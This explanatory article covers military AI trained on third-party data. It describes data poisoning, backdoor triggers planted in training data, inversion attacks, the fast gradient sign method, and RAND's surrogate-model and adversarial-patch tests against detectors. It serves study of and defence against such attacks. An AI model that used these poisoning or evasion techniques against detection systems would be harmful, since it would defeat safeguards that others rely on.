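# Third-party and adversary-accessible training data in military AI

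## Why militaries train AI on data they do not control

Third-party training data is material that an organisation uses to build an artificial intelligence (AI) system but did not collect itself or does not control. Armed forces rely on it for much of their AI. Software that finds vehicles in drone video, translates speech or drafts intelligence summaries is often trained partly on public image collections, text from the web, commercial satellite pictures, or image descriptions written by contractors' workers. An opponent can obtain some of this material as easily as the armed force can, and can change some of it before the software is trained on it.

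Access to training data matters because a system that recognizes tanks learns its own rule for what a tank looks like from examples, not from a written description. An opponent who has the examples can work out something about the rule, including where it is likely to fail, and one who alters them may change the rule.

### How a model learns from labelled examples

The model is the part of an AI system that does the recognising. In most current systems it is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that turn an input, such as a photograph, into an answer, such as "tank". Training sets those numbers using examples, called training data. A label is the answer that somebody has attached to an example.

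*The Battle with Data* (Whitty, 2022) explains to a military readership how a model is trained. The model receives an example and produces an answer. The training algorithm compares that answer with the example's label, which stands for the truth, and adjusts the model's numbers to reduce the error. It repeats this across the whole dataset, usually many times, to make the total error over all the examples as small as possible. A wrong label therefore counts as much as a right one, and a situation that appears in no example has no influence on training.

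*Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), by three specialists at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, describes how developers train and test a model. The developer first decides how well the model must perform, then alternates training with checks on progress, and starts again if progress stops too early. Finally, the developer tests the model on data not used in training. Even when a model passes, people can seldom work out why it gives the answers it does, so a fault introduced by the training data may stay hidden unless the test data happen to expose it.

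Some models learn without labels. Some of these group similar items together, while the language models behind chatbots learn mainly by predicting the next word in a text, which already contains the right answer. These models depend on the quantity and variety of their data as much as models trained on labels do.

Training requires many photographs of a vehicle because each one also contains incidental details, such as the season, the shadows and the road. These details vary only across many examples, while the vehicle stays the same. Civilian image recognition grew out of thousands or millions of labelled pictures of each object, which the internet made it possible to collect. Kai-Fu Lee, an AI entrepreneur whom Whitty quotes, says that "things fall apart" without certain conditions, including massive amounts of relevant data.

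A large collection can still be too uniform. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, gives the example of a model that will be inaccurate in below-freezing weather because it has no training data from such conditions. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former naval aviator, made a similar point about camera angles in a 2020 report summarised by the technology site Fudzilla. Armed forces may own a great deal of overhead satellite or drone imagery but very little from other angles. Developers of driverless cars who find such a gap collect more data, but an army often cannot. One algorithm in the same account was right only about 25 percent of the time, by a speaker's rough estimate.

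Berghoff and colleagues cite findings that up to 30 percent of the labels in an existing dataset may be false, mostly through honest error, and warn that too large a share of false labels can severely degrade a model. Armed forces' own records also contain errors. In February 2026, a US missile struck a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed 165 people. *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?* (Santoro, 2026) reports that a preliminary military investigation traced the strike to a Defense Intelligence Agency database, used as a reference for targeting, that had wrongly listed the school as a military facility for at least a decade. A developer who took labels from that database would have copied the mistake into a model.

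### Why large archives hold little usable training data

Armed forces own enormous quantities of imagery, recordings and reports, but Whitty describes labelled data for military AI as often scarce. Todd Myers, then automation lead at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government, had made a similar point at an AI conference, probably in late 2017. The trade publication Breaking Defense reported him as saying that even Google did not have enough labelled training data: "That's everybody's problem." The military also has several difficulties of its own.

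Militaries get few chances to photograph the objects their models most need to recognise. Wars between well-equipped states are rare, and in peacetime opponents keep new equipment out of sight. Whitty advises US forces to do the same by recording every occasion on which a rival's sensors might have seen a new capability, keeping equipment in hangars that block radio signals, and training only in suitable light and cloud. Whitty also suggests changing the shade of an aircraft's paint so that a rival's existing pictures no longer match. An opponent who takes the same precautions leaves US analysts with few examples, some of them out of date. Ukraine is an exception because it has built up a large archive in its war with Russia.

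Secrecy also limits the use of the data militaries do have. Only people with the right clearance may open a classified image, and only on approved computers, which excludes most civilian engineers and data-labeling firms. Commands and agencies also keep separate records and describe the same things in different ways. Deborah Frincke, then research director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US, told the same conference that her agency readily borrowed algorithms from outside. "If somebody else can do it, I don't want to be doing it," she said, as Breaking Defense reported. She said sharing data was harder because it was "precious".

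Labelling is a further obstacle because military data often requires specialists. Almost anyone can label a stop sign, but it takes a specialist to tell whether a photograph shows a tank or a decoy, or whether a radio signal carries a coded message or only noise. Frincke warned that without people who can establish the truth, a system may return a "mechanical answer" that lacks the accuracy its users want. The NSA partly addressed this by letting analysts mark each output with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, which produced new labels during ordinary work. This keeps the labels inside the agency but depends on analysts having time to check the outputs.

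Data from one sensor may also be of little use for training a model that relies on another. Radar records reflected radio waves and an infrared camera records heat, so the same truck looks different in their data, and its appearance also changes with the sensor's height. The National Academies note that much smaller changes, such as dirt on a sensor or an update to its software, can degrade a model's performance. An archive from an older camera may therefore poorly represent what its replacement will record, even when both have photographed the same places.

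Data is also scarce for models that transcribe or translate speech. These models need recordings and written text, but little of either exists in digital form for many languages and dialects. A military may have to operate where people speak one of them, with no time to collect the data itself.

Militaries still need new data after a model works. Whitty compares a military model to a pilot, who has to requalify at intervals. As opponents modify their equipment and new sensors come into service, someone must retrain the model on recent examples and check that it has improved. These examples are often at the front, where limited storage and bandwidth make them hard to send back.

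### The outside sources

Given these gaps, armed forces use data that others have already collected. Berghoff and colleagues observe that starting from an existing dataset is likely to be cheaper and more efficient than collecting one from scratch, but brings additional security risks. The main outside sources differ in what data they supply and who else can access them.

| Outside source | What it supplies | Who else may reach it |
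|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Images or signals, often with labels, that agencies and universities release for research | Anyone can download them; publishers and contributors can change them |
| Commercial imagery | Satellite and aerial pictures of places a force cannot easily visit | Other customers can buy it; people on the ground can arrange what it shows |
| Web text | Very large amounts of writing in many languages | Anyone can read it, and anyone can publish more |
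| Contractors' labels | Answers that outside workers attach to a force's images or recordings | The firm, its workers, and anyone who gains influence over them |
| Pre-trained models | A model that has already learned from a large collection | Anyone, where the developer has published the model; its supplier can also alter it |

Pre-trained models save the most work. A developer takes a model trained on one large dataset and continues its training on a smaller, related one, a technique called transfer learning. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) give the example of a model for self-driving cars that an armed force adapts to recognise military aircraft. They note that the leading models are few and often public, so an opponent can download the same one and search it for weaknesses. Because transfer learning changes only a small part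 of the network, they expect most of those weaknesses to remain. They think models that a force develops in a secure environment may be much safer but would cost correspondingly more. They base this argument on how such networks are built and do not test it on a military system.

The largest pre-trained models are foundation models, which are general-purpose, usually commercial models that users adapt to many tasks. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* notes that commercial language models such as ChatGPT and Claude learn partly from publicly available information, and that the Pentagon is already adopting such models through its GenAI.mil platform. A military that uses one depends on training data that it did not choose and usually cannot inspect.

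Interest in open material extends beyond the United States. The security company Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* describes a patent application that a Chinese state-owned defence research institute filed in December 2024. The institute proposed to train a military language model on intelligence from open sources, together with intelligence from human agents, intercepted signals, imagery and technical collection. The application does not show that the Chinese military uses such a model. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target*, militaries have an incentive to mix their own data with commercial and public material because decision support systems, the software that gathers information for commanders, generally work better the more data they take in.

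*Poisoned Wells Before The War*, a legal analysis from the Lieber Institute, stresses that civilian and military bodies now mix, reuse and share the same datasets, so interference with one dataset can spread well beyond the system an attacker was targeting.

The alternative is proprietary data, which an organisation holds itself and can keep from others. Using it removes much of this exposure, but for the reasons above there is seldom enough of it.

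### What an opponent can read or change

Read access is an opponent's ability to see or obtain the training data. For example, an air force might train an aircraft detector on a public collection of satellite images. An opponent could download the collection, notice that nearly all the aircraft in it stand on bare concrete, and park its own on grass. The detector might then miss them, even though the opponent has never seen the detector.

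Write access is an opponent's ability to add to the training data or change it. Suppose the same air force hires a firm to label pictures of vehicles, and one of the firm's workers, paid by an opponent, labels every missile launcher of a certain type as a lorry. The model learns this false label along with the correct ones.

Brian Sadler, a senior scientist at the US Army Research Laboratory, gave the best-known statement of how read access to training data helps an adversary. "If I know your data," Sadler told Breaking Defense after 2016, probably in late 2017, "I can create ways to fake out your system." The reasoning was that someone with the dataset can work out the model's likely blind spots. Breaking Defense added that good data is so hard to get that many datasets are widely shared, which gives a well-informed adversary at least a head start. Sadler said the laboratory was researching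 the problem but did not offer a measurement with the remark. Researchers at RAND have since tested how much an attacker gains from knowing the training data.

Read access to training data is useful partly because it lets an attacker practise. An attacker who cannot reach a military model can train a surrogate model to imitate it, and the imitation should be closer if both models learned from the same data. The attacker can use the surrogate to develop an adversarial example, an input altered so that a trained model misreads it. Whitty mentions the standard demonstration, in which researchers put stickers on a stop sign and a model misclassified it, though a person would still have seen a stop sign. The attacker then relies on transfer, which occurs when an attack designed on one model also works on another.

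Keeping a dataset secret does not fully prevent an adversary from learning what it contains. The National Academies describe inversion attacks, in which someone sends a trained model many inputs and reconstructs parts of its training data from the responses. These attacks can work even with limited access to the model.

Write access allows data poisoning, or deliberate changes to training data that alter what a model learns. Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS, 2026) uses the term more broadly, to include manipulating pre-trained models and the knowledge stores that AI systems retrieve information from. It calls poisoning a major strategic vulnerability because users may never see the original manipulation, only its effects in a search result or an analyst's tool.

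A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted in training, that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. Berghoff and colleagues illustrate it with road signs. An attacker slips pictures of stop signs with yellow sticky notes on them into the training data, labelled as speed limit signs. The trained model reads ordinary stop signs and speed limit signs correctly, but reads a stop sign with a yellow note as a speed limit of 100. Nothing in the training procedure prevents this, because the model can fit both the genuine and the planted examples while keeping its total error low. The model also passes its tests, because the usual test data contain no yellow notes.

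A military buyer cannot rule out backdoors by testing a model more thoroughly. According to the National Academies, checking a model against every input that might trigger one is intractable, and some backdoor attacks leave all the labels correct, so reviewing the labels would not reveal them. They recommend keeping attackers away from the data and monitoring the model's performance in operation.

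The likelihood of such tampering is a matter of judgement. Berghoff and colleagues thought in 2020 that the chance of targeted tampering may be very small for public material that a developer includes in a new dataset. They were more worried about ready-made datasets, because even a trusted supplier cannot be sure that nobody tampered with the data earlier. The National Academies wrote in 2023 that manipulation of open datasets can be difficult to detect even when a developer adds data from real missions, and that it can compromise the finished system. Both may be right, since an attack can be unlikely and also hard to detect.

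An opponent can influence a military's training data without using a computer, because a force that photographs enemy vehicles records whatever the enemy chose to show. Whitty suggests using camouflage consistently, so that equipment looks different in war from how it looked in the data used to train a rival's model. If every launcher carries a false panel during peacetime exercises, the model may rely on the panel, and the crews can remove it when fighting begins. The National Academies likewise list camouflage, concealment and deception among the possible ways to poison training data. Good security protects proprietary data from copying and dishonest labellers, but not from staged scenes.

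### Training data and data in use

A model learns from training data, then analyses new inputs once it is in use. Errors and attacks can enter at either stage, and press coverage of military AI often conflates the two.

An incident from spring 2026, during the war with Iran, shows why the difference matters. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September. An intelligence report had circulated across the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. According to Ynetnews' summary of CNN's account, *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command had entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open-source information with secret intercepts from government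 databases and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an official report, and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely, found out how the analyst had produced it, and called off the operation. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it had almost started a war.

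Homeland Security News Wire cites the episode as an example of the risks of combining data from different sources, and says analysts believed the components were bound for Iran. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, notes that CNN did not say where the ship was going or what it was actually carrying.

The known error arose in use, when the chatbot drew a false conclusion from the material it was given. Neither Ynetnews nor The Straits Times reports that anyone had tampered with its training data or with the intelligence the analyst gave it, and guarding the training data more closely would probably not have prevented the error. People stopped the operation in a late check, but US officials told CNN that no single set of rules yet defines how staff must verify AI output before they act on it.

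Data that a model receives in use can later become training data, however. When NSA analysts approve or correct a system's output, the system is trained further on their verdicts, and Whitty wants military models routinely retrained on fresh data. The National Academies warn that an adversary can manipulate data during retraining as well as initial training. A false report that deceives a model in use can end up in the next version's training data unless someone finds and removes it.

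## The RAND tests of what an opponent gains from knowing the training data

In December 2022, RAND, which does much of its research for the US government, published measurements that bear on Sadler's claim. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) imagined a near-future conflict in which US forces search for a valuable enemy asset using cameras, radar and intercepted communications. People can review only a small share of the material, so AI systems go through it first, and the enemy wants those systems to miss the asset. The team tested ways of causing such misses with all three kinds of sensor. One test compared attackers with and without access to the defender's training data.

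### How an attack made on one model can fool another

An attacker who holds a copy of a model can calculate which changes to a picture will hurt it most. Where training adjusts the model's numbers to reduce its error, the attacker leaves the numbers alone and adjusts the picture to increase it. The gradient, a standard calculation in training, shows for every pixel whether a lighter or a darker shade would raise the error. The fast gradient sign method, which the RAND team used, moves every pixel by the same small amount in the harmful direction:

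x* = x + ε · sign(∇J)

Here x is the original picture, x* the altered one, J the model's error, ∇J the gradient of that error with respect to the pixels, and ε the size of the step. When ε is small, a person still sees the same truck in x*.

This is a white-box attack, because the attacker has full knowledge of the target. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the target's internals and so cannot calculate its gradient. The attacker usually calculates the gradient on a surrogate model instead and hopes that the altered pictures transfer to the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) describes a stricter version, in which the attacker cannot test inputs on the target beforehand. An enemy of the United States would usually be in that position.

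Attacks can transfer because models trained for the same task tend to rely on similar features. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work that explains good transfer by how closely the surrogate's gradients align with the target's. The training data and the architecture (the type of network and the number and size of its layers) both affect this alignment.

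### Five levels of knowledge

The RAND team had to train many models quickly, so they used a small network and CIFAR-10, a public set of about 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 pixels square, of ten kinds of object such as cars, dogs and ships. The network classified 73 percent of ordinary pictures correctly, well below the best public models. The team then attacked it with 10,000 altered pictures at each of five levels of attacker knowledge.

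| Attacker's knowledge | Has the training data | Knows the architecture | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the model's exact numbers (white-box) | Yes | Yes | 65 | 8% |
| Data and architecture | Yes | Yes | 63 | 10% |
| Data only | Yes | No | 57 | 16% |
| Architecture only | No | Yes | 58 | 15% |
| Neither (black-box) | No | No | 55 | 18% |

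Knowing the training data raised the loss by 2 points, from 55 to 57, when the opponent did not know the architecture, and by 5 points, from 58 to 63, when it did. Knowing the architecture added slightly more, 3 points without the data and 6 with it. Knowing both added 8 points, more than the sum of their separate gains of 2 and 3, so a defender who has already lost one has more reason to protect the other.

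These gains are all small compared with the 55 points that the attacker achieved with neither, which is about 85 percent of the white-box result. Zhang and colleagues judged that even the black-box attack could disrupt a military operation. In this test, secrecy mainly increased the attacker's work. An attacker without the data has to find, label and check its own collection, which the team ranked as the most demanding of the preparations. They advise the Pentagon to prioritize protecting its training data and its models' exact numbers. According to a note to the study, leaked details gave the attacker only a minor advantage, and defenders should weigh the burden of secrecy against that.

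How much secrecy hinders an opponent depends on what the model is trained to detect. An army that wants to hide its own missile launchers can photograph them whenever it likes, from any angle. The rest of the defender's dataset may be harder to reproduce, including the backgrounds, the sensor and the other vehicles the model has learned to distinguish from a launcher.

### Why the data may be worth more than 2 to 5 points

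The attacker without access was supposed to have built its own dataset, but that dataset was probably very similar to the defender's. The team took the attack pictures from CIFAR-10. In a note, the team suggests that the black-box attack did so well because CIFAR-10 is very homogeneous, which let the attacker train a model very similar to the target. That explanation makes sense only if the attacker's training pictures also came from CIFAR-10 or something close to it. A real opponent's pictures would come from other cameras, places and seasons.

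The team tested a mild version of this difference by heavily blurring the attacker's training pictures, as if the two sides used different sensors. The target's accuracy under black-box attack rose from 18 to 20 percent, which would increase the attacker's advantage from having the real data from 2 points to 4.

Every attack also left the model's accuracy between 8 and 18 percent, near the 10 percent expected from random guessing among ten equally common categories, so it could not fall much further. A weaker attack might have shown a wider gap between attackers with and without the training data.

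The attacker's guess at the architecture was also close, with the right type of network but the wrong size. The report gives the defender's network 64 hidden layers and the attacker's 32, but a note describes the network as having three layers, so the figures may be layer widths. The 2-point gain might be noise, because the report gives only one figure per level and retraining the same network from a different random start can shift the result by a point or so.

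Alecci and colleagues separated the attacker's data from the defender's more clearly than RAND did. They collected pictures from Bing and Google and trained 72 models, across three architectures, to tell bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, or men from women. In about 13,000 tests, attacks did better when the surrogate and target shared an architecture, even if one had been trained on Bing's pictures and the other on Google's. When the architectures differed, most attacks came close to failing. This suggests that RAND's test made black-box attacks look more effective than they would usually be, because its surrogate and target had similar architectures.

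Alecci and colleagues also conclude that a different data source can weaken an attack. They compare Bing-trained surrogates attacking Google-trained targets with the reverse, which shows that the source matters but not how much an attacker would gain from the target's own data. Two of their other findings are relevant to the RAND test. Attacks transferred more easily to models that were less accurate to begin with, as RAND's was, and succeeded more easily against whichever category had fewer training examples. If the second finding holds for military models, the rare vehicles that matter most may be the easiest to disguise.

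In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, a newer study from the defence company Thales, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) attacked software that detects faked faces. All their surrogates and targets learned from the same dataset. Their strongest attack succeeded 99.6 percent of the time in the white-box case, 89.8 percent when the surrogate had another architecture, and 65 to 67 percent in cases they call "cross-dataset", where only the pictures under attack came from another dataset. They conclude that attackers do not need access to the defender's data distribution, but they did not test any attacker who lacked the benefit of the defender's training data.

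Neither study measures the value of military training data, but they suggest that an attacker who guesses the wrong type of network may do much worse than the attacker in RAND's tests. Guessing right may be fairly easy, though, because there are few leading pre-trained models. In RAND's figures, an attacker who knew the architecture gained 5 points from the data, compared with 2 for one who didn't.

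### Reserve models and scrambled inputs

RAND's team tested two defences for a force whose secrets have leaked. To prepare for the theft of a model, the force can divide its training data into parts, train a separate model on each, and use only one. If it has good reason to think an enemy has stolen that model, it switches to one of the others. The thief then holds only a surrogate for the model in use, so a white-box attack becomes a black-box one.

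The drawback is that each model learns from less data. Under black-box attack, a single model trained on all the data kept 18 percent accuracy, while three models, each trained on a third of it, kept 10 to 12 percent. The single model kept 8 percent after a theft, so holding models in reserve raises accuracy by 2 to 4 points if a theft happens and lowers it by 6 to 8 points if it does not.

As a rough calculation, suppose that an attack is certain and that the enemy has stolen the model with probability p. The single model's expected accuracy is 18 − 10p percent, while the reserves keep about 11 percent either way, so the reserves do better only if p is above about 0.7. This estimate favours the reserves because it assumes that the defender notices the theft and switches models before the attack. The team likewise thought the defence advisable only where such a theft was very likely.

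Reserve models may also share weaknesses. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) argues that systems hardened in similar ways remain sensitive to changes in some of the same parts of a picture, so an attack on one can work on the others. A force could vary the architecture as well as the data, but it would then have to develop and maintain several different systems.

The team tested scrambling as a defence against a leak of the training data. The defender rearranges the pixels of every picture in a secret way before the model receives it. An attacker who does not know the arrangement cannot build a good surrogate, even with the original data, and the team found attacks much less effective whatever else the attacker knew. But the networks recognise objects from patterns among neighbouring pixels, which shuffling destroys. The model lost 20 percent of its accuracy,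 and the report does not make clear whether this means 20 points or a fifth of the original 73 percent. The loss would apply to all pictures, including the great majority that nobody has tampered with, and the defender would also have to keep the arrangement secret.

### The Jeep, the patches and the drone

An attacker in the field can't adjust every pixel that an enemy's camera will record, so they have to change the scene itself, for instance with an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that disrupts a model when it appears in view. To test such patches, Zhang and colleagues fixed some to a Jeep Wrangler and laid others along its route around a remote property with buildings, dense vegetation and open desert. A professional photographer filmed the Jeep from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet.

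RAND's researchers trained three detectors, which are models that find and classify objects in a picture. They trained one on xView and one on Cars Overhead with Context, both public collections of overhead images, and the third on RAND's own drone footage of a Humvee in the desert. The attacker had full knowledge of all three, which is the best case for an attack. When the researchers added the patches to pictures digitally, detection fell almost to zero.

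The printed patches had much less effect. Without them, all three detectors located the Jeep in most frames, although the xView model often classified it as a building. With the patches, the Humvee and xView models marked the Jeep as two objects in the team's examples from about 100 feet. Above roughly that height, the effect disappeared because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

The team concluded that a patch might have to be as large as a football field to work at realistic distances, which would rule it out for anything that moves. They recommended running detectors on each image at several scales, because a patch that works at one scale is unlikely to work at all of them. Height is only a rough guide to the size required, because a patch works if enough pixels cover it, and a longer lens recovers some of the pixels lost to distance. A smaller patch may therefore work against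 a camera that zooms in to identify a vehicle, even if it would fail in a wide view.

An earlier field test at the University of Adelaide had more success. Du, Chen and colleagues (*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, 2021) put printed patches measuring 1,189 by 841 millimetres on car roofs, and in some tests laid strips on the ground around a car. They filmed from a tenth floor, 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres (about 200 feet). The detector's average confidence that a car was present fell to between 20 and 75 percent of its level without the patches.

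This was again a white-box attack, against a detector trained partly on Cars Overhead with Context. Du and colleagues also designed each patch using at least 500 pictures of the same street or car park, taken from the same height. An enemy could do this around a fixed base, but a moving vehicle passes through places its crew has not photographed from the air.

Several newer studies address the same problem but add less field evidence than their titles suggest. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report that digital patches on car roofs cut a detector's mean average precision, a combined score for finding and identifying objects, from 56 to 6 percent. A patch with a random pattern cut it to 20 percent, so most of the drop came from covering part of the car. The physical results in their paper come from the Adelaide team,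 whom they credit.

Other researchers have worked on making the patterns more practical. In *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) put the pattern in the area around the target and report that the attack transfers well between aerial detectors. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) reports real-world tests against several detectors, but on 1:24 scale model cars. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) uses shapes and colours closer to those of real military camouflage and tests transfer across four generations of one detector, but leaves physical decoys for future work. *VFACamou* (2026) describes clothing meant to hide people from both drones and human observers.

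These studies weaken the assumption that a useful pattern must be garish or designed for one detector. They do not overturn RAND's finding about distance. Overturning it would take a test on a full-size vehicle filmed from the height of a reconnaissance aircraft, preferably using a pattern designed by an attacker who had neither the model nor its training data.

### One detection every 3.3 seconds

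RAND's team also argued that a patch would fail on a moving vehicle even if it defeated the detector in 99 percent of frames. Video at 30 frames a second produces 100 frames in 3.3 seconds, so the detector should find the vehicle about once in that time. The team thought this was enough for a clever program to follow the vehicle accurately. The 99 percent assumption favours the attacker, since no patch in the field test came near that rate.

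According to a note, the estimate holds only if errors in different frames are uncorrelated, as if each frame were an independent draw. The chance of missing the vehicle in 100 consecutive frames is then 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. Over ten seconds it falls to about 5 percent, and over a minute it is negligible.

A patch that works in one video frame will probably work in the next, because the frames are a thirtieth of a second apart and show the same vehicle from nearly the same angle in the same light. Successive frames are therefore not independent trials. The Adelaide results also suggest that a patch's effect persists across frames. In the car park, the detector's average confidence fell to 21 percent of normal for a blue car in the shade but only to 75 percent for a white car in the sun, and such conditions can last for minutes.

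If each success or failure lasted ten seconds, the detector would still find the vehicle in 1 percent of frames, but those frames would come in ten-second runs about 17 minutes apart on average. A vehicle could drive a long way between runs. Each run would also give the defender a long, clear sighting, which is easier to act on than a single frame that might be a false alarm. The 3.3-second figure is therefore correct as an average but a poor guide to how long a vehicle could stay hidden.

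Woo and Lee suggest checking detections for consistency over time, since a patch may leave unusual patterns from one frame to the next. Software that tracks objects between frames makes hiding harder, but it can also be attacked. They cite PapMOT, a 2024 attack that uses printable patches to disrupt both object detection and tracking.

### Radar reflectors and altered voices

Synthetic aperture radar builds a detailed image from radio echoes recorded along an aircraft's or satellite's path. Paint has little effect on such an image, so the team considered corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that send radar signals straight back. A reflector one foot wide can produce an echo like that of a very large object and hide nearby objects.

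The team did this test entirely by computer. They trained a detector on MSTAR in Context, which places radar pictures of ten types of military vehicle from the public MSTAR collection on larger backgrounds, and then added simulated radar reflectors to the pictures. The detector's mean average precision fell from 57 to 32 percent when a reflector sat at the centre of each vehicle, but did not change when reflectors stood at random places in the scene. After the team retrained the detector on pictures with reflectors, it scored 56 percent on such pictures. The team also noted that bright spots attract attention and might prompt the defender to send a camera.

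The recovery depended on knowing about the attack, because a defender has to notice an attack before retraining against it. The team acknowledges that this is hard when the attack is designed to go unnoticed. Larger reflectors, which they did not test, might hide a vehicle completely.

Retraining can also fail when conditions change. After Serrano and colleagues retrained their detectors on pictures altered by the fast gradient sign method, the average success of white-box attacks fell from 86 to 32 percent on familiar kinds of picture but rose from 53 to 66 percent on pictures from the other dataset. RAND tested its retrained radar model only on the kind of scene it was trained on, so the near-complete recovery may not carry over to new terrain.

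For intercepted communications, the team tried to stop software from identifying people by their voices. The software named the right speaker 82 percent of the time in Mandarin recordings. A sophisticated attack that adds almost inaudible noise reduced this to 70 percent. Two cruder methods that needed no training data reduced it further, to 56 percent with ordinary static and 32 percent with a lower sampling rate. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the sophisticated attack, which was designed for use against transcription software and had to transfer to a different task. That attack also needed full knowledge of its target and did not work after an actual radio transmission.

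### Combining the sensors

The team's preferred protection was to combine sensors. An enemy would then have to defeat several systems at once, because a printed patch does not fool a radar and a reflector does not disguise a voice. The team drew its lessons about this from the March 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and did not build and attack a combined system itself.

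The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software reclassified the pedestrian at least six times. Each time, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. The team inferred that a simple majority vote among sensors can fail, because a situation that causes an error in one may cause errors in the others. They recommended a system that keeps track of each object over time even when its classification changes. This requires several working sensors covering the same area and software to match their findings, and the study does not estimate the cost.

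Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects posed less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implied. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) similarly argue, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, that many such threats are too unlikely, or too easy to handle by other means, to justify hardening models against them. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) considers ordinary cyberattacks on AI systems often more practical than adversarial ones, provided that the attacker can get into the network. *Adversarial Patch and Camouflage Attacks on Aerial Object Detection*, a 2026 review, however, calls a patch that reliably hides a vehicle a practical way to defeat aerial surveillance, because the attacker needs no access to the detector while it is running. RAND's patches were not that reliable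 above about 100 feet.

The RAND conclusion covers only hiding objects from a model. The team left out decoys, which make a model report objects that are not there and waste the time of the people who check its findings. The attackers in the tests could read the training data but not change it.

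## MSTAR and xView, two public image collections used in military research

In some of RAND's tests, the researchers gave the attacker the defender's training data. A real opponent can get some military research data almost as easily. US defence agencies publicly released two of the collections RAND used, MSTAR and xView. Researchers in several countries, including China, have trained models on them and published accounts of where those models fail.

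### MSTAR

MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) was a US programme of the 1990s that developed software to identify vehicles in radar images. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology, and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) released part of the programme's data. The public set covers ten types of vehicle. Nine are Soviet designs, including the T-62 and T-72 tanks, and the tenth is an American bulldozer. Each image shows one vehicle at the centre of a small square of ground, at a resolution of about 30 centimetres. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) dates the set to 1995 and puts its size at 14,557 images.

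Researchers were using the public release by November 1997, according to AFRL's *Publications involving the MSTAR Public Release Data* (2004). That list, compiled in October 2003, had more than 100 entries. AFRL's *Available Data* page still lists MSTAR among some 20 collections on its public website.

Liu and colleagues found that more than half of studies on recognising targets in radar images still rely on MSTAR. Researchers still use it largely because collecting a new set is expensive, as it requires flying a radar over the vehicles. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, which describes a later US collection, gives this expense as the likely reason that the field's leading dataset was over 20 years old. *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR* describes a cheaper substitute, radar images of model vehicles. MSTAR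 also includes the raw radar measurements and the angle of each image, which many other sets lack.

*Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) could therefore compare many methods on the same images. People who design attacks use MSTAR for the same reason. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) tested white-box attacks on digital images against eight networks trained on MSTAR, and the fast gradient sign method, which RAND also used, succeeded about 70 percent of the time on average.

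MSTAR's users include researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which belongs to the Chinese military. In 2023 a team there published a detailed analysis of what neural networks learn from the American images.

### xView

xView came from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, then the Pentagon's office for working with commercial technology companies. They released it in 2018 for a public competition to build better object detectors. Lam, Kuzma and colleagues (2018), in *xView*, describe more than a million labelled objects in 60 classes, spread over 1,400 square kilometres. The pictures came from commercial WorldView-3 satellites, at 30 centimetres per pixel. *cofga* (2021) counts 1,127 large images and about 280,000 vehicles.

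The team looked up the coordinates of mines, ports, airfields and other sites in open databases and chose images from several continents. Trained workers at a single facility drew a box around each object. To check the work, experts labelled a sample of every batch themselves. A batch passed if, in that sample, the workers had found at least 95 percent of the experts' objects and at least 75 percent of the workers' boxes were right by the experts' standard.

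xView's 60 classes include small cars, cargo trucks, oil tankers, helicopters and storage tanks, which interest both intelligence analysts and relief workers. None of the classes is specifically military. DSIAC's *Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA)* (2019) lists national security and disaster response as the purposes of the release.

The trade magazine EOmag described the competition as open to individuals and organisations worldwide. Hugging Face's *xview subset classification* page sets out the licence for a derived version. The licence requires users to credit the makers and share any modified version on the same terms, and it forbids commercial use. It does not stop a foreign intelligence service from studying the pictures.

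### ATRNet-STAR, a Chinese replacement for MSTAR

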